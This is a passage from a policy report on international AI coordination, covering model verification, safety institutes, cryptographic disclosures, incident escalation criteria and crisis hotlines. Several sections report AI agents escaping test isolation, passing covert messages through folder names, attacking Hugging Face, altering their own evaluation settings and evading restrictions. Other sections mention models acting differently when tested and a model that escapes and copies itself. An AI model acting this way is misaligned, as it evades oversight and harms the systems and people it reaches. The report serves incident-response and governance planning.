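One such claim is that the company is selling the same model the specialists tested. A *hash function* turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called a fingerprint. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, and nobody can work out the weights from it. The specialists record the tested model's fingerprint in December. In January, somebody they trust calculates the released model's fingerprint on the company's own computers. If the two match, the company has not swapped the model, though it may still have added or removed safeguards around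 it.

Specialists can also test a model remotely by sending it tasks and observing what it does, while the weights stay with the company. If the model copies itself, they know it can, but a failure to do so is much weaker evidence that it can't. Better instructions or more attempts might have succeeded, and some models behave differently when they appear to be under test.

A company that has found a way to break a code can prove it without explaining the method. A doubter encrypts a random message and gives the company only the encrypted version. If the company returns the original, it has shown that the code can be broken. If a full attack would need too much computing power, the two sides can agree to use a smaller version of the code for the test.

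None of these methods can show that something does not exist. Country A cannot prove that it has no second model, hidden training run or undisclosed worse result, which are exactly what a rival would worry about. Chip purchases and electricity use offer clues, but a data centre that trains a new model can look much like one that serves a popular chatbot. No such test can reveal intentions either.

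Many governments are poorly equipped to carry out even the checks that are possible. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to the end of August. Most did fairly well on institutions and worse on technical evaluation and verification. Fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses. Governments may do more in secret, but a foreign partner cannot easily rely on secret arrangements.

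### What the AI safety institutes have done

Governments already share some testing methods through a network of AI safety institutes, which are state organisations that evaluate advanced models. Britain and the United States founded theirs in November 2023. At a summit in Seoul the following May, Britain, the United States, Japan, France, Germany, Italy, Singapore, South Korea, Australia, Canada and the European Union agreed to form the network. Kenya, the only African member, has since agreed to join.

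The network's joint exercise in July 2025 dealt with how to evaluate AI agents, especially for leaks of sensitive information and for cybersecurity. Agents are harder to test than chatbots because a chatbot gives an answer that a tester can mark, whereas an agent takes many steps with tools the tester has chosen. Two careful teams can get different scores from the same model if one allows more attempts or supplies better tools. Joint exercises help specialists find such differences before a government has to act on a foreign result.

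Common methods may also make companies more willing to cooperate. In April 2024 Politico reported that many AI companies had not let government testers examine their most advanced models before release. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said many companies were waiting for the British and American institutes to agree on common rules. The two institutes had agreed that month to run at least one joint test.

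In December 2025 the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the British institute as coordinator. The new name leaves out the word "safety". The American institute had dropped the word in June 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in October 2026 it changed its name again to include "Super Intelligence". The Commerce Department gave the American institute the job of guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The institute can still compare tests with foreign partners, but they may wonder whether its positions reflect scientific judgment or American trade interests.

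China is not a member of the network, but Chinese specialists have other contacts with Western colleagues. Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance led the World Internet Conference's work with Qiao Qian of Renmin University and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and the British Standards Institution contributed. They want governments to coordinate evaluations so that the evidence is "comparable, interpretable and reviewable", which is close to what the network is trying to do without China. They left out military uses, which probably made it easier to work together.

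A dispute over hacking could make it harder for Britain to act as a go-between, even though it coordinates the network and its researchers work with the Chinese institute. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre predicted that China would very probably use AI often for hacking by 2028. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson replied that such claims would hurt Britain's credibility in cooperation on AI safety, according to Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026).

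### Sharing plans instead of secrets

Rivals might find it easier to exchange plans than test results. Mengesha starts with the published safety policies of leading AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which set out the abilities that would make a company add safeguards or hold back a model. These policies mostly cover what happens inside one company before something goes wrong. If prevention fails, cloud companies, power grid operators, regulators and other developers must act together, but none of them knows what the others intend to do. Mengesha calls this the *coordination gap*.

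One of Mengesha's examples resembles Country A's problem. A model escapes from its developer's computers but fails to improve itself, so nobody can tell how dangerous it is. The existing policies have no explicit trigger or response for such a case. The developer, the companies whose servers hold the copies and the governments concerned might first discuss it during the emergency.

According to Mengesha, the gap persists because preparation benefits everyone while only a few organisations pay for it. Companies also prefer to keep their intentions vague, since a firm promise would leave them less room to bargain with regulators and competitors. Uncertainty makes the problem worse. In laboratory games about climate change, cooperation collapsed when players did not know the threshold for catastrophe, even though they understood the stakes and would have preferred to cooperate. Each player expected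 the others to contribute too little.

The proposed remedy is a *Scenario Response Registry*. An independent panel with rotating members would write a library of possible emergencies. AI developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would then file plans in a standard form, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. A public authority would compare the plans and look for gaps. It might find that a developer expects cloud companies to shut down stray copies of an AI while the cloud companies are waiting for a court order. Those who filed good plans could get easier access to government contracts or computing power. They could also put up a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when their stated trigger occurred.

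Mengesha considers a global registry unrealistic for now and would start with national registries or registries shared by two friendly countries, using compatible formats so that they could be joined later. A basic version needs only scenarios, willing participants, a reviewer and regular exercises. Nobody has tried this with AI, so the case for it rests on comparisons with nuclear safety, infrastructure protection and disease control. The World Health Organization's experience with COVID shows that states can have agreed procedures and still not cooperate.

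Plans suit a consultation body because they reveal little about how advanced a country's models are. Country A could promise to delay any model that copies itself in a test, without admitting that it has such a model. But a plan can also help an enemy. If Beijing knew exactly what would make Washington shut down a data centre, it might try to trigger a shutdown. Mengesha acknowledges that organisations can also file impressive plans that they have no ability or intention to carry out. Joint exercises would expose some of these plans, and governments could start with accidents, where neither side gains from the other's confusion.

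### The weaknesses in cryptography

In late 2026 several governments had to handle a real secret of this kind. From the summer onwards, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and the American testing centre that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. VandeHei reports that they had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work. The administration asked the companies to pause it, but it is unclear whether they all did.

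The public learned of the discoveries on 2 December, when the NSA and two other agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The same day, the NSA called the discoveries a "significant threat" (The Korea Herald, 2026, *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'*). The two descriptions are compatible, because an attack that criminals cannot yet carry out can still matter to an army whose secrets must last for decades. The NSA warned that adversaries already collect encrypted messages, hoping to read them later.

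Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). Ollie Whitehouse, the centre's chief technology officer, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid but would not name the algorithms. This is another way to confirm a claim without revealing its content, but it works only for people who trust the British government.

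The European Union was in a worse position. Its member states worried that the US government was not giving them full information, and officials had to judge the risk and calm the public with little reliable evidence, according to Zerkalo.az's *Европа опасается новых угроз кибербезопасности из-за недостатка информации из США* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. The Belgian cryptographer Bart Preneel asked whether Europeans would ever see the algorithms. Politico compared the episode with the spring of 2026, when Anthropic announced how well its Mythos model found security flaws and Europe had to make sense of partial news from the United States. Nothing in the companies' statement or Whitehouse's account suggests that anyone told the Chinese government.

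In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models, and had promptly reported them to the government. The companies restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They did publish the remedy, a move to post-quantum cryptography, which is newer encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic had been much more open about a different finding. Its AI had found a theoretical attack on some of the mathematics behind the newer encryption, and the company showed the results to outside cryptographers and the American government before publishing them on 30 November. That attack has no practical effect on today's systems, so it seems reasonable that Anthropic published it while the two companies withheld their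 methods for attacking systems in use.

#### What a consultation body could have added

A consultation body could have given every member the same early warning. Replacing encryption takes years, so the months between the summer and December were valuable. The body could have told member governments which systems' encryption to replace first without explaining how the weaknesses worked.

They could also have compared deadlines. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know the findings best, now plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, though they had earlier expected to take several years. Britain still asks organisations to move their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030, and an American executive order sets the same year for part of the government's move of its most important systems. Officials from the other member states would have had good reason to ask why the deadlines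 differ by more than three years, even though a company can change its systems faster than a country can and post-quantum encryption already protects about 70 per cent of British internet traffic.

China's membership would have had some value too. On 30 November researchers at Finnish and Chinese universities credited Chinese AI models with helping to find 63 weaknesses, 25 of them critical, in technologies meant to protect information against future computers, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026). Countries that switch to post-quantum encryption on American advice also need to know about flaws in the new products. The Chinese work also suggests that Washington cannot count on secrecy to keep such discoveries in one country for long.

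A duty to consult would still not have made the NSA name the algorithms to Chinese officials, because breaking codes is part of its job. Its Chinese counterparts would be just as unwilling to say which American codes they could read. Beijing might have learned where to direct its own models from even a vague warning in August. The body would probably have brought the warning forward by some weeks or months and spread it more evenly, but the technical details would have stayed with those who already had them. The body would also have had to check that the encryption on its own messages was still secure.

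### The distillation dispute

American officials were already worried about theft because of *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. After the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, White House officials publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models. In September the administration issued a cybersecurity warning about the practice, according to the Center for American Progress.

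Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. The administration reportedly considered acting against Chinese models that anyone can download, but American technology companies objected. The administration still had not acted shortly before the September talks.

The dispute over distillation limits sharing because safety tests produce the same material that distillation uses. A specialist who tests a model's safety with ten thousand tasks collects ten thousand answers that could train another model. Washington is therefore unlikely to let Chinese specialists test an unreleased American model remotely, or to send them full transcripts. It could still describe the test and report the pass rate, which is useless for training. But Chinese officials would then have to trust the reported rate or the word of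 a third country's specialists.

American specialists can test downloadable Chinese models without asking, while the leading American companies keep their weights private. Beijing would therefore learn more than Washington from an equal exchange of test results on models already on the market. Washington would gain mainly from results for unreleased Chinese models.

Before the September talks, a commentary from China's state broadcaster set two conditions for discussing AI with the United States. The first was that the two sides should distinguish genuine security threats from technological competition, and to Beijing, accusations of distillation look like competition. The second was that American rules should bind American companies just as firmly.

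The Center for American Progress recommended keeping distillation and chip controls from dominating the talks. It suggested that the Americans open with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face break-in and take questions from the Chinese. The break-in is a good subject because it was already public, and a frank account of how the agents escaped would have revealed little that helps anyone build a better model. The think tank still wanted Washington to guard other technology closely, given China's record of taking foreign companies' intellectual property.

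### Relative gains

Even if nobody stole anything, a government might refuse to share because its rival would benefit more. Political scientists call this a concern with *relative gains*, meaning what a state gains compared with its rival. Suppose that sharing a safety technique is worth 2 to the United States and 3 to China. If Washington considers only its own gain, it shares. If it subtracts all of China's gain, the result is −1 and it keeps the technique to itself. If it subtracts half, the result is 0.5 and it shares.

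A government that feels this way will still share information if it benefits from its rival's safety. The Center for American Progress argues that better control techniques give no long-term competitive advantage, and that withholding them makes someone else more likely to build a model nobody can control. On this view, the United States might gain from publishing its research even if China published nothing. If Chinese companies built the techniques into models that people everywhere download, those models would be safer for Americans too. In the example, the technique might then be worth 4 to the United States, enough for even a government that subtracts all of China's gain to share it.

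The argument for sharing is strong for methods that only detect or contain a runaway model. It is weaker for techniques that make models more obedient, since obedience also makes a model more useful as a product and as a weapon. A rival with safer models might also feel able to develop them faster. Governments would have to judge each technique separately, and the companies that know most about a technique have a commercial interest in whether it is shared.

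Whether it is safe to share a security flaw depends as much on timing as on content. A description of the flaw mostly helps attackers until a fix exists and mostly helps defenders afterwards, though attackers can still exploit anyone who hasn't installed the fix, as happened with WannaCry. The cryptographic weaknesses fall between these two cases because a fix exists but much of the world has yet to install it. Advice to install it quickly is safe to share with everyone, but details of the attack will stay dangerous for years.

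Withholding information would do more harm to a country's own interests if the body had more members. If the United States refused to warn China in a body of two, the immediate harm would fall mostly on China. In a body of thirty, the same refusal might expose allied banks and hospitals, along with the American companies that depend on them. But the United States can also warn its closest allies privately, as it warned Britain, so a standing body would have to offer it something better than private warnings.

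## Joint crisis management

A standing body could offer states a way to act together, beyond private warnings. Suppose copies of Country A's model escape and start running on rented servers in three other countries. Country A can warn its allies, but only the governments and companies in those three countries can switch the servers off, and one of them may be a rival that Country A has not warned.

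An *AI crisis* is an event that an AI system has helped to cause, in which serious harm is under way or close and officials must decide faster than their normal procedures allow. Most AI failures fall well short of this, and a country can handle many of the rest alone. Governments have few tools for responding to the others. The Future Society, a non-profit, judges the existing ways of responding to AI risks across borders inadequate in a report introduced by Berkman Klein Center's *The Case for Cross-Border AI Incident Infrastructure* (2026).

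### Three types of crisis

In a *loss of control*, the developer can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down a model. Governments should find this the easiest crisis to cooperate on, since none of them wants an uncontrolled model on its servers. It may also be the hardest to end. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* warns that firewalls and malware detection may not be enough, and that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

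In *large-scale misuse*, people use a working model to do great harm, for example by releasing a pathogen or breaking into many hospitals' computer systems at once. There is a culprit to catch, who may live in another country or work for its government. The developer may be unable to help, because it can block a customer who uses the model on the developer's computers but not somebody who has downloaded it.

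A state may also mistake an AI-caused event for a rival's attack. If AI agents from a badly isolated test got into a foreign electricity grid, the intrusion would look much like an enemy's preparation for war. A similar mistake happened in January 1995, when Russian radar crews took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile, and aides brought President Boris Yeltsin the briefcase for ordering a nuclear strike. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crews.

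In the first hours of a crisis, officials may not know which type it is. An AI model acting outside human control can look like a criminal attack, and both can look like a foreign military operation. Officials therefore need to share what they have observed before they agree on what it means.

### From detection to review

In the earlier example of the escaped copies, a cloud company in Country B would probably detect them first, because a customer it cannot identify has rented hundreds of chips. In other crises, the developer, a victim or an intelligence service might notice first. Gomez and Machado report in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that some state-run influence campaigns left no signal in any AI developer's systems, and that only intelligence services and journalists found them.

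Country B's testing institute would then classify the event with help from the developer, who can say whether the model is theirs. A shared form would save time. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* sets out one with 29 criteria that countries can adapt to their own laws.

A national contact point alerts the body's secretariat to an incident, and the secretariat alerts every member. This works only if companies have told their governments about the incident. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that American law require developers to report an incident to a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it.

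The members' delegations and specialists consult the same day. They have to decide who shuts down which servers and when, since copies that survive the first shutdown might move. They also have to agree on what to tell the public, and Country A has to persuade its rival that this is an accident. The duty to consult does not oblige them to agree, and Country B can act alone if it thinks waiting is dangerous.

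Regulators, police and cloud companies carry out the containment, since the body cannot. Country B may discover at this point that no official has the legal power to close a private data centre. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) suggest that governments look for such gaps beforehand by imagining that a model escapes to rented computers today, then asking who would detect it, which agency would be responsible and what powers that agency would need.

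Once the copies are gone, specialists from several members review what happened. Civil aviation is a good precedent, because its international rules require accident investigators to aim only at preventing accidents and not to assign blame.

### Deciding when to tell other states

An *escalation threshold* is an agreed criterion for when a government must report an incident to other states or handle it jointly with them. If the threshold is too high, warnings arrive late, and if it is too low, officials get so many that they stop reading them. RAND found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should set off an emergency response.

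*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to set criteria for escalating AI incidents. It is based on the law as of April 2026 and on rules from medicine, finance, aviation and other fields. Officials work through eight criteria in order to classify each incident as *escalate* (states must coordinate), *alert* (they should share information or offer help) or *discard*.

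1. **Did AI help to cause the incident?** If officials are unsure, they keep the case open while they gather evidence.
2. **Does a legal exclusion apply, for example for military systems?** The framework adds no exclusions of its own.
3. **Has one of three emergencies occurred?** A model has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; the weights of a dangerous model have leaked and nobody has confirmed that they are contained; or the developer cannot confirm that it is able to correct or shut down a system or a network of agents. Any of these means escalation at once, even if no harm has occurred.
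4. **Does the incident share a root cause with an earlier one?** Officials add the harm together if the two happened within about 30 days and share a technical component, within 60 days and share a setting or type of user, or within 90 days and involve the same behaviour in different models.
5. **How bad is the harm?** Officials first check that it belongs to a recognised category, such as physical injury, financial loss or invasion of privacy. Level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic) on a five-level scale leads to escalation.
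6. **Does stopping the spread require other countries?** Confirmed harm in two countries leads to escalation. So does harm that is still spreading across borders, if it is irreversible or if containing it requires action abroad. Other harm that is spreading across borders leads to an alert.
7. **Has a contained incident left permanent damage that affects other countries?** One example is a corrupted set of financial data on which foreign systems depend.
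8. **Has a near miss exposed a weakness that other developers may share?** This leads to an alert.

Country A's laboratory result meets none of the first seven criteria, because the copying happened only in a test and harmed nobody. It does meet the eighth, so Country A would owe the others an alert. American and European law would probably not have required a report. Gomez and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act and California's law on frontier models mostly require companies to report only after harm has occurred. In California, even the theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death, injury or damage to property. But the developer might never learn of such harm, because it cannot see how the thief uses the model.

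To judge whether damage is irreversible, officials ask whether they can stop the process, regain control of the system, restore its technical state and, finally, restore what society has lost. They start from the worst estimate that fits the evidence and lower it later, because lowering it too early may permanently rule out some responses.

Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten documented incidents and classed five as escalate, two as alert and three as discard. The criteria worked best on single, severe events in which AI's role was clear, such as a state's AI-assisted spying campaign. They worked less well on harm that builds up. For example, the chatbot Grok at its peak produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented. One such image scores low, but the pattern rule let the researchers assess the images together and escalate the case. Even so, they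 report that it did not reach level 4 in any category on the numerical scale. Two governments could easily score such a case differently, and one of them would then see no reason to contact the other.

#### The health rules

The International Health Regulations, which the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted in 2005, set a much shorter test. A national office asks four questions about an event: whether its effect on public health is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk that it will spread abroad, and whether there is a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade. If any two answers are yes, the state must notify the WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment, even if it does not yet know the cause. States must always report smallpox, wild polio, SARS and new types of human influenza, whatever the answers.

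If AI had the same test, Country A would have to report its laboratory result, because the result is unusual and the model can spread abroad. But nearly every new AI failure is unusual and nearly every popular model has users in many countries, so requiring a notice after two yes answers might produce an overwhelming number of them. The health system can handle its notices partly because notifying the WHO does not declare an emergency. The director-general decides that separately, after taking expert advice. An AI body could likewise set a low threshold for sending a notice and a much higher one for joint action by its members.

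#### The nuclear rules

Under the 1986 nuclear convention, the duty to notify depends on whether a release could cross a border and affect another country's safety, and hardly at all on severity. The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, introduced four years later, rates events from 1 (anomaly) to 7 (major accident). It is meant to inform the public, so a rating does not create a duty to notify.

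The 2011 Fukushima accident showed why that separation is useful. Japanese authorities first rated the accident 4, then 5, and raised it to 7 a month after it began. A neighbouring country that waited for the correct rating would have waited through the most dangerous weeks. The fifth criterion for AI has the same flaw, though the third and sixth partly make up for it.

Whether an incident could cross a border is a less useful test for AI. A radioactive cloud takes hours or days to reach another country, but a model on the internet is within reach of nearly every country at once. States would have to report almost every incident if a possible crossing were enough, and their notice would come too late if they waited for proof that it had happened.

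#### Deadlines in Europe, America and China

Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Other harms have longer deadlines. A company need only mention near misses in its later reports on a serious incident, which it may file up to 60 days after resolving the incident. California allows 15 days for most incidents and 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, and New York allows 72 hours.

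These reports go to the company's regulators, who have no general duty to tell a rival state. In a fast crisis, five days for the company and a few more for its government could use up all the useful time.

China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued guidelines for generative AI services that sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. The guidelines divide the response into prevention, monitoring, rescue and recovery, which are similar to the stages of a joint response.

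So far, Chinese rules mainly deal with harmful content and ordinary security problems. Zhang and colleagues want the rules to cover catastrophes too, by requiring developers to state in advance which dangerous abilities would make them add protections. A framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, already proposes "yellow lines" for early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risks. Officials from both countries could start by working out which of China's four levels matches a "severe" incident on the five-level scale. This would reveal no secrets and would save them from having to argue about it during an emergency.

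### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) reconstructs the episode from OpenAI's reports and an investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research.

The agents were supposed to work in isolation. One of them concluded that its task was impossible, noticed that it could create folders in a shared store of software packages, and began leaving messages in the folder names. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had exchanged over 1,000 messages. About 1,200 agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face that lasted several days. OpenAI later reported that on 19 July five agents had also run commands on its own research computers and changed the settings of the evaluation.

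Ortega's definition of an incident would have given the earliest warning. Before releasing a model, a company would write down why the model does not threaten national security, and anything that weakened one of those claims would count as an incident. If OpenAI had written such a document for its test and claimed that the agents could not communicate, their first exchange of messages would have started the 24-hour clock, before the attack on Hugging Face. Ortega designed the rule for models already on the market but notes that it could also cover internal use.

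Under the eight criteria, the response depends largely on whether OpenAI could confirm that it was able to stop its agents. If it could not confirm this, the third criterion required immediate escalation. It is reasonable to conclude that it could not, because the agents had access to OpenAI's own computers, but the company could reply that it was able to end the test at any time. In that case, the incident would probably result in an alert, because nobody died and the failure exposed a weakness that other developers might share.

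The pattern rule might also have applied. From May onwards, other OpenAI agents had been editing a dormant German-language programming wiki, despite having read-only internet access. They made about 17,000 edits under more than 3,700 invented names, sharing answers and ways around their restrictions. Whether the two episodes count together depends on whether officials classify the shared cause as a technical fault, which has a 30-day window, or a type of behaviour, which has a 90-day window. It also depends on whether anyone had noticed the wiki by July.

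| Rule | Country A's laboratory test | Break-in at Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Eight criteria of Gomez and colleagues | Alert | Alert, or escalate if OpenAI could not confirm control |
| Health rules, applied to AI | Notify | Notify |
| 1986 nuclear convention, applied to AI | No duty | Only if the damage could have reached users abroad |
| EU code of practice | No prompt report | Five days, if the breach counts as serious |

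METR published its findings in August. In July, Washington had no agreement with Beijing that would have required a warning, because the two governments did not agree on their alert channel until September.

With an early warning, other states could have asked their own developers to check whether test agents shared any storage. They could also have told companies to examine files they had recently downloaded from Hugging Face, which supplies models to users worldwide, and searched for the same intruders elsewhere. Only OpenAI and Hugging Face were in a position to stop the attack itself.

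Simon's main point, that a group can coordinate well and still be wrong about its situation or exceed its authority, helps explain how a state could mistake an accident for an attack. The agents divided up work, and one of them came to direct hundreds of others, but they organised around a false belief that a grader would inspect the record of their work. A foreign government that saw 700 well-organised intruders would reasonably have suspected another state, even though the agents were largely concerned with how they would be graded.

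The agents also coordinated badly at times. They overwrote one another's work, and some impersonated others until a few began to sign their messages cryptographically. Governments would also need to sign their alerts to guard against impersonation, though a signature proves only who sent a message. Simon did not have the agents' full transcripts, and the investigators caution that their automated tools may have overstated how well the agents coordinated.

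Simon's earlier research on how people communicate in disasters covered the kidnapping of three Israeli teenagers. A military gag order left the public without official news, and rumours spread on WhatsApp faster than anyone could check them. If governments said nothing for days about an AI crisis, rumours would probably spread the same way, including about which country was to blame.

### What hotlines have achieved

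During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev took hours to arrive. The following year their governments set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow. It used teleprinters instead of telephones because written messages gave leaders time to think and reduced the risk of translation errors.

The line proved useful during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Moscow why American aircraft were heading for the area, so that Soviet officers would not conclude that the United States had joined the war. An AI alert would often have the same purpose. But leaders can also lie over a direct line. In December 1979 Jimmy Carter used it to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked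 for help, and Carter said publicly that this was untrue.

China and the United States have had more trouble reaching each other, although their leaders have had a direct line since 1998. On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew landed on the island, where China held them for 11 days. For hours, Chinese officials did not take calls from their American counterparts. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to the Chinese defence minister, who declined. China's defence ministry said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

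The equipment worked both times. Chinese officials probably did not want to speak before their leaders had settled on a position, and some in Beijing think crisis lines make it safer for American forces to operate close to China. Officials would face a similar problem after an AI accident, because the first call would come when they knew the least and had the most to be embarrassed about.

Routine use may help keep a crisis channel open. Operators in Washington and Moscow test their hotline every hour. Since 1988 the two countries have also run nuclear risk reduction centres, staffed day and night, that exchange notices about missile launches and other military matters. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, it said it would keep sending launch notices. This does not prove that routine use keeps a channel open, because governments may maintain the channels they find useful. But if the staff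 of an AI channel sent each other something every week, answering would not commit either government to anything, and an unusual silence would be informative.

In December 2026 Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, called for AI crisis hotlines with China. She told the Doha Forum that the two countries "need not agree on everything" but could agree on hotlines, incident reporting, testing and keeping humans in control (Lin, 2026, *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China*). She also asked developers "from Silicon Valley to Shanghai" to let independent experts test the most advanced models before release. A hotline is of limited use once people have downloaded a dangerous model, since "released models cannot be recalled".

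It makes sense for an intelligence chief to propose this, because services like MI6 help governments decide whether an intrusion was a foreign attack. But Chinese officials may be less willing to admit an accident if foreign spies are on the other end of the line. Ten countries would also need 45 lines if each pair had its own, compared with ten lines to a shared secretariat, and with separate lines an alert might reach some capitals hours after others.

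### Can diplomats keep up?

Some AI crises will escalate before diplomats can meet. Gomez and colleagues cite an experiment in which a single doctored image could compromise up to a million AI agents, because each affected agent passed it on. If the number of affected agents doubles every minute, it grows from one to a million in 20 minutes.

Stock exchanges already have this problem. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs reacting to one another briefly wiped out nearly $1 trillion of market value within 15 minutes. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when prices move too far. Members of a consultation body could similarly agree in advance that cloud companies will suspend any server running a listed model, and discuss afterwards when to switch it back on. But if the list identified models by fingerprints of their weights, a copy with even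 one changed weight would go undetected. A false alarm might also shut down a system that a hospital needs.

Chatham House argues that this preparation has to come before the crisis, because improvising everything would take too long. Mengesha and colleagues tried to find out which preparations would be useful in the widest range of crises. In their pilot, joint international action and mobilising institutions ranked near the top under most ways of setting priorities. When they counted only measures that could decide the outcome, mobilising institutions fell almost to the bottom and the ability to restrict a model's deployment came first. Loss of control was among the crises for which governments seemed least prepared, and in some of those scenarios 12 of the 13 abilities rated in the pilot were indispensable. The researchers rated only 13 of 65 abilities, each at most twice, and treat the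 numbers as illustrations. Still, it is plausible that consultation would help in many crises but that someone else would usually have to stop them.

Other crises leave plenty of time. Intruders were inside the software company SolarWinds for about 14 months before anyone noticed, and in that time its compromised updates reached roughly 18,000 organisations. The agents at Hugging Face needed days. In these slower cases, most of the delay is in detection, which a faster diplomatic channel would not speed up.

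### Will states admit their failures?

A government that has lost control of a model has obvious reasons to keep quiet. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly about Chernobyl until 28 April 1986, two days after the explosion, when workers at a Swedish power station had already detected the radiation. A stray model emits nothing as easy to measure as radiation, although foreign cloud companies and victims might notice it. Even after an incident becomes public, its source may remain unknown. Gomez and colleagues report that over a third of recent AI incidents cannot be traced to a known developer.

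The health regulations, revised in 2005 after China concealed the early spread of SARS in 2002 and 2003, let the WHO act on unofficial reports and ask the government concerned to confirm them. A first reply is due within 24 hours. On 31 December 2019 the WHO's office in China learned of the Wuhan outbreak from a notice on the city health commission's website, then asked for more information. The WHO could ask early, but it had no guarantee of a full answer. An AI body could give its secretariat the same right to question a member when a company, a researcher or another state reports a possible incident.

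States also need to face fewer penalties for reporting honestly. In November 2021 South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. Similarly, if a state reports a dangerous model, other countries might ban its companies' products. Members could promise not to impose such bans for, say, 30 days after a voluntary report, except where a ban is necessary to contain the danger. Under the EU's code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Neither protection would persuade a government to reveal a military project, or an accident it expected nobody to discover.

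## Coordinating national rules

A government that reports a dangerous model may find that its neighbours don't consider it dangerous, because each country's law classifies AI systems differently. These differences also intensify the AI race. The table lists ways governments can reduce them, from the weakest form of coordination to the strongest.

| Form of coordination | What governments do | What a consultation body can contribute |
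|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Show others a draft rule and hear their comments before adopting it | All of it |
| Shared definitions | Use the same terms and thresholds in otherwise different rules | The agreed text, which each government then adopts |
| Mutual recognition | Accept another country's test instead of repeating it | Comparison of tests; regulators need authority at home to accept them |
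| Common minimum standards | Keep national rules at or above an agreed floor | The standard and reviews of compliance, but no enforcement |
| Binding common rules | Owe one another a legal duty to apply the same rules | A draft; the duty itself needs a treaty |

Members of the World Trade Organization already have to notify one another of many draft technical regulations and leave time for comments.

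Shared definitions are hard to agree on because governments use different criteria to decide which AI systems to regulate. The European Union presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, while California's law on frontier models starts at 10²⁶. A model that took 5 × 10²⁵ is therefore covered by the EU rule but not by California's. The US federal government looks at a model's hacking ability instead, and China's rules depend largely on whether a service can influence public opinion.

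China already practises mutual recognition in aviation. As *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) points out, Chinese law recognises foreign aircraft certificates and crew licences if the rules behind them meet the minimum standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. Such recognition depends on a common minimum, because a regulator is unlikely to accept a foreign licence without knowing what the pilot had to do to get it.

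Governments need a treaty when they want to legally bind their successors to a promise or give foreign inspectors a right of entry, but they can do a good deal without one. The International Organization for Standardization, for example, was founded without a treaty and has published more than 24,500 standards.

### Does regulation cost a country its lead?

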